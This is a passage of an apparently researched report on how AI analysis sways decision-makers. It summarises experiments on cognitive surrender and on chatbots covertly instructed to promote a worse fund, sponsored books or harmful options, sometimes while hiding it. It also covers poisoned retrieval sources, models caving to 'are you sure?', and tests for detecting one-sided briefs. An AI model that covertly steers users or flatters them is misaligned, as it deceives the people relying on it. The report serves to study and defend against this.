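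Claude did almost the opposite in the T-shirt pricing study, where it usually gave in after one challenge. If a chief executive asks "are you sure?", one model may try to persuade them and another may apologize, and neither response is good evidence about whether the original answer was right. Stackpole reports that the researchers advise checking a model's work outside the conversation.

The study shows how GPT-4 replied to challenges, but measuring how much it steered the consultants would take a comparison with similar people who had no AI. An earlier experiment on 758 BCG consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, included this comparison. On work that GPT-4 could do well, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that was 40% higher in quality. On a task chosen to be beyond its ability,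 they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it.

GPT-4 is now old, and its successors can probably handle many tasks that it could not. But the gain and the loss both came from the same habit of using the model's output, and an executive rarely knows in advance whether the model can handle the task she has given it.

### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow an AI when it is wrong. In three experiments, conducted in a university laboratory and online, a total of 1,372 participants answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. One such question might say that a factory and its warehouse cost $110 million together and that the factory costs $100 million more than the warehouse. The warehouse costs $5 million, but most people first think of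 $10 million.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they were right. The table shows the share of correct answers in these two experiments.

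| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using AI as an aid while continuing to think, as with a calculator.

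The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The planted mistakes were ones people tend to make anyway, and those working alone were wrong 54% of the time. Out of 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, about 80 ended with its answer, but about 54 would have ended in a mistake regardless if the people who consulted it were about as able as those without it. On that assumption, the chatbot turned about 26 right answers into wrong ones. The overall results give almost the same figure. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points across all questions on which the chatbot was wrong, and people consulted it on 52.8% of these, so the fall was about 27 points per consultation.

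That is still a large effect, but relying on the chatbot wasn't foolish. If it is right with probability $a$, having it available improves a group's accuracy whenever

$$71.0\,a+31.5\,(1-a)>45.8$$

This holds if the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment it was right on about half the questions, so people with access to it averaged about 51%, versus 46% for those without. A person who expects a good model to be right 90% of the time has an even better reason to use it.

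The increase in confidence is harder to defend, because confidence rose by 12 points while accuracy rose by only about five. People with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Chatbot users also weren't significantly less confident when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. An executive whose staff use AI may therefore hear fewer doubts even when the AI has made mistakes, which would add to the uncertainty absorption that already happens in organisations.

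Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot, from 20% to 42%. But they also made people much better at solving the questions alone. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was about 19 points lower than without AI among people who had pay and feedback, and about 12 points lower among people who had neither. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduce the accuracy people lose when their AI is wrong.

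The participants were laboratory volunteers and online workers solving puzzles in a single session, so the findings may or may not have the "significant implications for anyone managing people" that Wharton Executive Education (2026) claims. A careful person can check the answer to one of these puzzles in a minute, but nobody can check that quickly whether an acquisition will pay off, so executives might rely on AI more than the participants did. Executives also have colleagues who will argue with them and weeks to change their minds, which might make them rely on it less.

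### Trust before and after experience

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports what senior officials said would make them trust AI. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned the research from the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for AI. The researchers interviewed 30 analysts, officials and others between June 2023 and January 2024. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies responded to a fictional threat to an election. The officials received assessments that supposedly drew on an AI system for classifying data, but the researchers had invented both the system and its output.

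Officials trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. For example, they might accept that 400 accounts had posted the same message within an hour, but hesitate over a finding that a foreign government was behind them. They were also more willing to trust AI-derived intelligence when it was backed by non-AI sources whose reasoning they could follow. They wanted strong assurances about the system's performance and security before making a decision that depended on it.

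Corroboration is a good standard if the sources are independent. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign government is responsible for an incident, and an AI report is four times as likely to blame that government if it is guilty as if it is innocent. If the report blames the government, her estimate should rise to 50%. If an equally reliable second source agrees, her estimate should rise to 80%, as long as that source's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the second source is an analyst who started from the AI's output, as reviewers did in the British consultation trials, her estimate should stay much closer to 50%. Hughes and colleagues also warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the AI was meant to save.

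These 16 people make or shape government decisions, so they are closer to the executives this report covers than anyone else in these experiments. But the exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI changed their decisions. They also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them appear more cautious. Few of them would probably have used such systems regularly when they gave their views. Hughes and colleagues expected that as decision-makers grew more comfortable with AI-derived intelligence, they might want less assurance, and that special briefings on its limits might eventually become unnecessary.

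That comfort could be a weakness if it makes people easier to mislead. Rønning (2026) tested this in a trial at the University of Stavanger in Norway, reported in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*. The participants were recruited online, reported at least a year of formal responsibility for leading others, and worked through three cases. One group received helpful AI advice on the first two cases, while the other worked on those alone. Both groups then received misleading advice on the third.

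The first case asks for the market value of a warehouse whose seller hopes for about $5.2 million. Comparable sales suggest $4.44 million, and the AI advice warns against anchoring on the seller's figure. In the second case, a job candidate passes a test that 95% of elite candidates pass, but so do 5% of ordinary ones. Only 1% of candidates are elite, and the AI advice correctly works out that the chance he is one of them is

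$$\frac{0.01\times 0.95}{0.01\times 0.95+0.99\times 0.05}\approx 16\%$$

In the third case, a company has spent $90 million on an AI model and needs another $10 million to launch it. A competitor already sells a better and cheaper one, and forecasts suggest that a launch would lose money. The AI recommends launching anyway to protect the $90 million, although that money is gone whatever the company does. Its advice has the same headings as before, and under "Bias risk" it warns that stopping would be a sign of loss aversion. The trial tests whether leaders who have just received two good answers in this format move further towards the bad advice than leaders who haven't.

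The trial is complete, but its registry entry, last updated on 6 November 2026, lists no results. Rønning aimed for at least 200 leaders and extended recruitment by about two weeks, but ended with 102. Of these, 53 received the earlier advice and 49 did not. With groups this small, the difference in the share choosing the launch would have a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points. The trial could detect a large effect of familiarity but would probably miss a moderate one. According to the entry, a null result would not be evidence that familiarity has no effect.

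### Persuasion, deference or saved effort

People might follow an AI tool because its arguments convince them (persuasion by content), because they think AI is competent regardless of its arguments (deference to the source), or because accepting its answer saves them the work of finding their own. These explanations call for different remedies. If a chief executive's directors find the arguments convincing, she should get them the opposing arguments. If they defer to AI, hiding that a brief came from AI might help. Neither remedy would do much for directors who accept the answer because they haven't had time to think.

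The MIT Solve experiment gives the best evidence for persuasion by content, because two of its groups differed only in whether they saw a rationale. The total effect of the AI on agreement with its verdicts splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{rationale}}-A_{\text{alone}}=(A_{\text{rationale}}-A_{\text{verdict}})+(A_{\text{verdict}}-A_{\text{alone}})$$

Each $A$ is the share of decisions that match GPT-4's verdict, including coincidental matches by screeners who never saw it. The first bracket measures the effect of adding reasons. The second must come from deference, saved effort or a reasonable belief that GPT-4 knew something, because those screeners saw no arguments. The content of the reasons doesn't account for all of the first bracket, since a page of analysis can also look more authoritative than a single word and save screeners from writing their own.

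The Nvidia result is also consistent with the content of the AI's answers persuading the executives, because models tend to be optimistic about shares and the executives became more optimistic. Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including the models' reliance on past trends, deference to authority, the AI's lack of emotional caution and the social pressures in a group of peers. Their experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

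The evidence for deference comes mainly from differences between people. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in reported trust in AI was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. The officials in the British exercise expressed much less deference, although they were discussing intelligence on a threat to an election.

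None of the experiments in this section gave people the same text under different labels, which researchers would have to do to separate deference from persuasion. In the acquisition, such a test would give half the directors a brief that names a model as its author and the other half an identical brief that names the strategy team. Any difference in their votes would have to come from the label.

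If people defer to the chatbot to save effort, they should defer more when they are busy and less when they have something to gain from thinking. The higher rejection rate with pay and feedback fits this, but Shaw and Nave gave people both together, and the feedback would also reduce deference by revealing the chatbot's mistakes. Their second experiment tested time pressure by giving some participants only 30 seconds per question. These participants didn't rely on the chatbot more. They consulted it on 50% of questions, compared with 54% for those without a limit, and followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75%. However, consulting the chatbot took up some of their 30 seconds, whereas an executive who receives a finished brief doesn't have to spend time asking for the analysis.

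In the *Strategy Science* study, people with the chatbot reported more information overload. AI may reduce the work of producing an analysis but add to the work of reading it. A busy executive might then skip the analysis and go straight to the recommendation.

### Where expertise helped

Expertise gave people little protection in these experiments. Rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise in the MIT Solve experiment, according to an earlier conference version by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), also titled *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. BCG's consultants, whose job includes analysing companies, did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a business task it couldn't do. The Nvidia experiment included only managers, so it can't show whether rank reduced the harm, but rank didn't prevent it.

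Across their three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short reasoning test, and people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, were less likely to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers. Neither trait is the same as knowing the subject. A chief executive's 30 years in her industry might help her spot a false claim about it, but none of these experiments tested senior people on decisions in their own field with the usual time and staff.

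How people use an AI's advice may matter more than their prior knowledge. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that screeners who examined GPT-4's recommendations closely, and challenged them when necessary, were better at using them. But these screeners chose to look closely, and they may already have been better judges. In experiments that randomly varied people's circumstances, outside help was more reliable. Pay and feedback helped in one experiment, and a conversation with colleagues helped in another.

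Parra-Moyano and colleagues therefore recommend combining AI with discussion. Their experiment tested the two separately, so it can't show whether discussion would still make people more cautious if they had all asked the same chatbot first.

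## Experiments in which the AI was set to favour one option

In most of the experiments with managers, nobody had decided which option the AI should push, so the size of any steering depended on what the model happened to prefer. Other researchers have told an AI which option to promote, usually picking it at random, and then counted how many more people chose it. With two options, A and B, they can add up the steering in both directions without observing anybody who had no AI:

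$$\text{gap}=P(A\mid\text{AI promotes }A)-P(A\mid\text{AI promotes }B)$$

The average effect in one direction is half the gap.

These experiments measure how far an AI can sway people when it is set up to favour one option. They don't show how often real tools are set up this way, and ordinary AI analysis can make people more accurate. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions before and after reading an LLM's analysis, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. GPT-5.1's analysis led people to correct a wrong answer in 25.6% of cases and to change a right answer to a wrong one in only 2.4%.

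### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with a right answer whatever the market does. Online participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, which the researchers later converted into pounds. They decided how much to invest each period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious share index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. For somebody investing $x$ units per period, the second fund is better if

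$$0.97\,(x-6)>0.91\,(x-2)$$

This holds when $x$ is above about 67. The index affects both funds equally, so even an unusual taste for risk could not justify choosing the worse one.

One group of 300 investors chose without advice. Others first had to send at least one message to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to promote one of the two funds. When the researchers asked the model neutrally about 1,000 randomly chosen investments, it picked the better fund 99% of the time.

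Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how that share changed with different advisers.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot provided by a bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Ordinary person paid to promote the fund | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
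| Financial adviser paid to promote the fund | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The investors without advice could see both funds' fees, so they come close to a full-source benchmark. Compared with them, the chatbot with no stated owner raised the share of good choices by about 24 percentage points or lowered it by about 29, depending only on its instructions.

People who would have chosen well on their own were also vulnerable. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 88% picked the right fund without advice, but only 48% did so after the bank's chatbot promoted the wrong one. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough to protect people. But some of these investors may have been right by luck, because people commonly choose the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happens to be the right one for large investments. That habit gives the wrong answer for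 smaller investments, and only 28% of smaller investors chose correctly without advice. People who follow a rule of thumb without knowing why it works are easy to talk out of it, and a chief executive who understands her industry might be harder to persuade.

### People paid to promote the same funds

The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, a large bonus for a study that typically took 14 minutes. The bank's chatbot still moved investors further than ordinary people did, by about 10 points when promoting the better fund and 14 when promoting the worse.

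AI's advantage over professionals is less certain. Greubel and colleagues recruited advisers who listed financial advice as their job and matched them with 200 investors. These advisers closed more than half of the gap in persuasiveness between ordinary people and AI. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors resisted, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not establish that a chatbot is much more persuasive than a skilled human adviser.

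It is also unclear why the chatbot did better than ordinary people. Its conversations had about as many messages as those with human advisers, and both relied mainly on the funds' costs. The human advisers gave clear recommendations about as often, which counts against the idea that they held back out of conscience. GPT-5 mini rated the persuasiveness of each conversation on a nine-point scale, giving the AI's advice an average of 6.2 and the humans' 4.7. Allowing for these ratings shrank the AI's overall lead in success from 12 points to 2, although about 6 points remained after the researchers also allowed for differences in language. GPT-5 mini was rating its own work, which makes it a poor judge, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a different company's model, gave similar results.

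Investors also knew whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, so some may have trusted the AI because it was an AI. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Christoph Merkle in which participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

### Promotion that shoppers rarely noticed

Researchers can measure steering in a choice with no right answer, such as which book to read, by promoting some options at random. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly designated "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

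The table shows how many participants chose a sponsored book. About 20% would have done so by chance. The table also gives the average detection score, which is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
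| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. When the chatbot was set to promote sponsored books, it more than doubled the share of people choosing one, and the result didn't differ significantly among the five models. Only 22% of the people it tried to persuade reported any bias. Most of those who did could correctly name the books it was promoting, so the difficulty was in suspecting bias in the first place.

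Hiding the promotion reduced sponsored choices by about 20 points. A vendor that wanted to steer executives without being caught might have to accept a similar drop. Even so, hidden promotion led to many more sponsored choices than showing sponsored books first.

An earlier experiment found a smaller steering effect, and more people noticed the steering. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 528 people in Britain spent up to ten minutes asking a chatbot based on GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The chatbot had instructions to emphasise one book's strengths and play down its weaknesses without lying. It mentioned the favoured book about 15 times per conversation and the other about nine. The gap in choices between the two directions of steering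 was 36 points, an average effect of 18 points in each direction, compared with about 26 for the chatbot with no stated owner in the fund experiment.

In Werner and colleagues' experiment, 39% of participants failed to notice the steering, compared with 78% of the participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment who were not warned that the chatbot would try to persuade them. But Werner and colleagues gave participants more help than executives usually get, by telling them that the chatbot served a seller who preferred some books to others and by paying them a bonus for correctly answering whether it had tried to influence them.

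### Whether disclosing the interest helps

In the fund experiment, disclosing the bank's financial interest made almost no difference to the results, although Greubel and colleagues had expected it to weaken the chatbot's influence. Investors using the bank's chatbot were told that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the results with and without this disclosure differed by less than one point, with a margin of error of about eight points.

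This disclosure left out the most useful fact, the identity of the fund that earned the bonus. Professional investors can discount a bank's "buy" rating because they know which way the bank is biased. The investors here knew only that there was a bias, so the sensible response was to ignore the recommendation and compare the fees themselves, but few seem to have done so.

Salvi and colleagues revealed the direction of the bias by labelling each sponsored book. The share of people choosing one fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The groups also took part in separate studies about three weeks apart, and because people weren't randomly assigned between them, the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, more than half the people who had received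 a warning and could see the labels chose a sponsored book.

Some of them may have liked the book and not cared who was paying. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept it about as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues then told everyone what the chatbot had been doing and offered the choice again. In each persuasion group, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that people don't learn from a label that the descriptions themselves are part of the sales effort.

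In Werner and colleagues' experiment, even people who correctly identified the steering were more likely to choose the promoted novel. Together, the three experiments suggest that disclosing the vendor's interests at the bottom of a brief may do little to protect an executive from steering. European law may not require even that disclosure. Greubel and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but not whose interests it serves.

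### Choices that would harm the person

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared a neutral AI agent that tried to help people with a manipulative one that secretly promoted a harmful option. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations, which were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap device with a subscription that would exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an agent, which ran on GPT-4o.

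In emotional situations, participants shifted towards a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative agent and 13% with the neutral one. In financial situations, they did so in about 62% of cases with the manipulative agent. The paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8% for the neutral agent, so the difference was about 33 or 27 percentage points. Participants moved to the best option in only 5% of financial cases with the manipulative agent, compared with 32% with the neutral one.

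A third agent had the same secret aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. It changed no more choices than the simpler agent. In the financial situations, however, 29% of its users mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the simpler agent. Someone who wanted to steer a decision would therefore need little expertise in psychology, and adding psychological tactics could make people suspicious.

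These results are a weaker guide to real decisions than those of the fund experiment, because participants had nothing to lose and were playing a character with a given budget. The agents also knew each participant's scores on a personality test. Every group used AI, so the results show only how a manipulative agent's effect differed from that of a helpful one, which may itself have changed people's minds.

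### Selection, wording and recommendation

The investors in the fund experiment could see the fees, so the chatbot couldn't hide the decisive facts. Its influence must have come from how it explained those facts, what it recommended and how far people trusted it. Clear recommendations seem to have mattered a good deal. Across human and AI advisers, the success rate was about 35 percentage points higher in conversations with a clear recommendation than in those without one, after allowing for the types of argument used. But the advisers chose when to recommend clearly, and they may have done so when the investor already seemed willing.

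The book experiment measures the effect of order separately. When the chatbot put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, it raised their share about 7 points above chance. Instructing it to persuade added another 34 points. This second increase combines the effects of selection, wording and recommendation, since the persuading chatbot wrote much more about sponsored books (67 extra words on average) and attached more warnings to the others.

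Salvi and colleagues found that making the alternatives look worse predicted the chatbot's success in promoting the sponsored books better than praising those books did. The two strongest predictors were adding caveats to the other books, which is framing, and describing them so briefly that they had little appeal, which is closer to selection. The chatbot rarely invented claims. It praised the sponsored books so often that the researchers could hardly test whether praise worked, and it may have criticised the alternatives most when the reader was already easy to persuade. A brief on the acquisition that followed this pattern would give two pages to buying the company and one cautious line to waiting until the lawsuit ends.

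Changing the documents an AI reads can also steer the people it advises. In *The Illusion of Choice*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied a system that retrieves documents and answers from them. They corrupted some of its sources and told the model to reframe what it found. In an artificial task with known right answers, accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 points for AI agents deciding on someone's behalf. The researchers changed the sources and the wording together, so their separate effects are unknown. These figures are also the largest falls, and a typical one may have been smaller.

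After the researchers disclosed that systems might be manipulated, 60% of the people with the manipulated system recognised it. But people also reported manipulation 30% of the time when there was none. If one system in ten were manipulated, about four out of five of their accusations would be wrong. The agents made false accusations more often (48%). When new evidence arrived, however, they corrected their first decision 93% of the time, compared with 40% for people.

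However, in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), small changes in how the researchers presented a choice affected LLM agents more than they affected people. If an executive lets an agent decide, the agent may recover well from false evidence but be more easily swayed by the layout of the options than a person would be.

This kind of manipulation is especially relevant to the acquisition because the target company wants a high price and supplies much of the file. It could influence what the chief executive's AI tool reads without having access to the tool.

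### How far the results carry over to executives

The experiments didn't set out to recruit executives, and their participants had very little at stake. In the fund experiment, the index grew by 18% per period on average. At that rate, an investor who put in all 100 units lost about 6 pence by choosing the worse fund, and nobody could expect to lose more than 9 pence. Few people would check a chatbot's arithmetic to avoid such a small loss. In the book experiment, most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. A chief executive considering a $100 million purchase has far more reason to question the advice, and her board will probably insist that she does.

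Other features of the experiments make the results more worrying. The researchers chose options that were close in value or unfamiliar, so that people would have few strong preferences to overcome. Executives often face close decisions too, because their staff settle the easy ones. In the fund experiment, most investors sent the chatbot only one message, so much of its influence came from a single written answer. A brief is also a single written answer, and a busy executive may have no more time to question it than these investors took.

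*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this type of research to public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Public policy is closer than novels to what officials decide, but having an opinion on a policy is different from being responsible for it.

Staff are an executive's main protection, and how much they help depends on where they get their information. Suppose three directors vote on a choice like the one between the funds, each is right as often as the investors were, and their errors are independent. Without AI, the majority is right 70% of the time. This falls to 56% if one director has consulted a chatbot that promotes the worse option. If all three have consulted it, the majority is right only 27% of the time, below the 34% for a single director who consulted it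 and decided alone. The vote magnifies the chatbot's influence because each director is now more likely to be wrong than right.

Executives also use the same tools for months, while these experiments lasted one session. In that time, a chief executive might learn that her tool always finds reasons to buy. She might just as easily come to trust it after it answers several small questions well, and a promoter who understood this would have the tool give bad advice only on a large question.

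## How to detect steering in AI-generated analysis

A chief executive may not learn from experience alone that her AI tool is biased towards buying, so her staff can use four kinds of test to check for that bias directly.

| Test | What it compares | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source comparison | A brief with the material behind it | The full file and a list of relevant points | Facts that nobody collected |
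| Paired inputs | Briefs from two almost identical requests | Access to the tool and many runs | A lean that appears in every version |
| Cross-comparison | Briefs from several runs, models and analysts | Other models, and people who haven't seen the AI's work | Omissions that all of them share |
| Decision test | Choices made from the brief and from the full sources | Hundreds of comparable readers | Opposite effects that cancel out |

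Comparing a brief with its sources can reveal a fault in that brief. Paired inputs, cross-comparisons and decision tests mostly show how a tool tends to behave, so they are most useful before anyone relies on it for a large decision.

### Comparing the brief with its sources

An analyst who hasn't seen the brief reads the file and lists every point that bears on the decision. If she read the brief first, its choice of topics would influence her list. She notes which option each point favours and gives it a weight. A colleague then marks each point as present in the brief or missing from it. Coverage of the favourable points is

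$$C_{\text{for}}=\frac{\text{weight of favourable points in the brief}}{\text{weight of favourable points in the sources}}$$

They calculate $C_{\text{against}}$ in the same way, and $C_{\text{for}}-C_{\text{against}}$ is the brief's lean.

The acquisition brief contains three of the five favourable findings and none of the five unfavourable ones. With equal weights, coverage is 60% for the purchase and 0% against it, a lean of 60 percentage points towards buying. A single overall coverage score can't detect a one-sided brief, because any brief with three of the file's ten findings scores 30%, including one with only bad news.

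Weights can change the result. Suppose a longer brief includes four of the five findings on each side, and the unfavourable one it omits is the lawsuit. With equal weights, coverage is 80% on both sides and the brief looks balanced. If the lawsuit has a weight of six and every other finding a weight of one, coverage of the unfavourable findings falls to 4/10, or 40%, and the brief leans 40 points towards the purchase. The analyst should set the weights before anyone sees the brief, so that someone who wants it to pass can't give the lawsuit a low weight after seeing that it was omitted.

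When there are more than two options, the staff should calculate coverage for each one. If the file contains three arguments for waiting until the lawsuit ends and the brief contains none, coverage for waiting is zero, even if the brief treats buying and not buying fairly.

The matching step also requires judgement. "Some legal matters remain open" refers to the lawsuit, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the company might lose $20 million. A sensible rule is to count a point as present only if the reader could use it in the decision. Coverage doesn't measure wording. Staff could add Alessa and colleagues' framing-change fraction for that, but the classifier's mistakes would produce some false alarms.

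### Letting software make the list

Listing the points in 600 documents by hand takes too long for most briefs, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract short facts from documents relevant to a question and label each one "vital" or "okay". An LLM then checked which facts appeared in an answer. They applied this method to systems entered in TREC 2024, a public evaluation of search technology in which human assessors also scored answers.

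The automatic scores produced much the same ranking of systems as the human assessors' scores, but the two agreed less on individual questions. The method therefore looks better suited to choosing a tool than to judging a single brief. The LLM also seemed stricter than people when deciding whether an answer contained a fact, so staff shouldn't compare a model's coverage figure with a person's.

In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions about a source, then counted how many could be answered from a summary. They compared the resulting coverage scores with people's ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the results for the larger of their two models.

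| Material | Agreement with people on coverage (tau) |
|---|---|
| Social media posts | 0.26 |
| Scientific papers | 0.44 |
| News articles | 0.50 |
| Government reports | 0.52 |
| Patents | 0.74 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means the method and the human raters put about 76% of pairs in the same order, which is useful but far from reliable. An older question-based measure scored −0.36 on the government reports, though the result was not statistically significant. Asking one model for a rating can also fail. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found that ratings by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had almost no relation to people's views of coverage on government reports (−0.06).

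Of these materials, the government reports are the most like an executive's file. They average more than 27,000 words, but the method generates only six to twelve questions per document. If a report has 40 relevant points and each question covers one, at least 28 points go unchecked.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave the unanswered questions back to the model and had it revise its summary. Among patent summaries with low coverage, the average score rose from 43% to 79%. Some of this gain may come from tailoring the summaries to the questions, since the same method supplied the questions and scored the answers. Revising the summaries of scientific papers lowered their average score for factual consistency from 0.78 to 0.73.

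A high overall rating can hide how much a summary leaves out. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to rate eight models' summaries of 445 contracts. The models' average completeness scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 out of 1, yet the summaries contained only 6% to 20% of the facts on a fixed list taken from the contracts. Most of those facts may have been trivial, so the summaries weren't necessarily poor. But a chief executive who saw a completeness score of 0.89 would probably not guess that four-fifths of the listed facts were missing.

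Fahimi and colleagues therefore separate main facts from supporting ones. One of their scores multiplies the share of main facts that a summary keeps by the share of supporting facts that it leaves out:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{main facts kept}}{\text{all main facts}}\times\left(1-\frac{\text{supporting facts kept}}{\text{all supporting facts}}\right)$$

A brief with six of eight main facts and four of twenty supporting facts scores 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. If the writer removes the four supporting facts, the score rises to 0.75. This scoring makes sense for a news digest, but it would be a poor measure of an executive's brief if the list treated caveats as supporting facts, because it would then reward uncertainty absorption.

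AI judges may also mistake omissions for fabrications. When five models had to condense several documents into 100 words, the judge's scores for avoiding invented content fell from nearly 10 out of 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. Fahimi and colleagues attribute the fall to the judge treating missing details as fabrication. Staff who trusted these scores would search the brief for false statements instead of missing information.

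The list of relevant points may itself be incomplete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short lists of words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model tested had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged words one at a time, but 0.48 when it had to list every word that qualified. In a separate test, models detected wrong additions to a list six to seven times as often as omissions. The models in these tests answered without first reasoning at length. Allowing GPT-5.1 to reason almost eliminated the gap between judging and listing for simple rules.

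A model that writes both the brief and the list could omit the lawsuit from both, and the brief would then appear to cover everything. The work on judging and listing suggests a safer procedure, in which staff write a rule for relevance, such as "anything that could change the price by more than 5%", and a model judges each passage of the file against it.

### Asking an AI what is missing

It would be quicker to give a model the file and the brief and ask what the brief leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a much easier version of this task on 14 models. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

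The best model at finding removed lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on computer code. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they retested scored at least 86%. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone using them to check whether a brief omits one crucial fact.

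Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate parts of a text to one another, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line, but it would be little use on a brief, which rewords everything. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

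A test from August 2026 comes closer to checking a brief. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took medical notes based on consultation transcripts, checked them against the transcripts, and made flawed copies. Some copies had one fact removed, and others had a statement added or altered. An AI judge then read the transcript and one version of the note. The table shows how often four methods flagged a note.

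| How the AI checked the note | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Scored accuracy and completeness eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listed the transcript's facts, then checked each one in the note | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Did the listing and checking in one prompt, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

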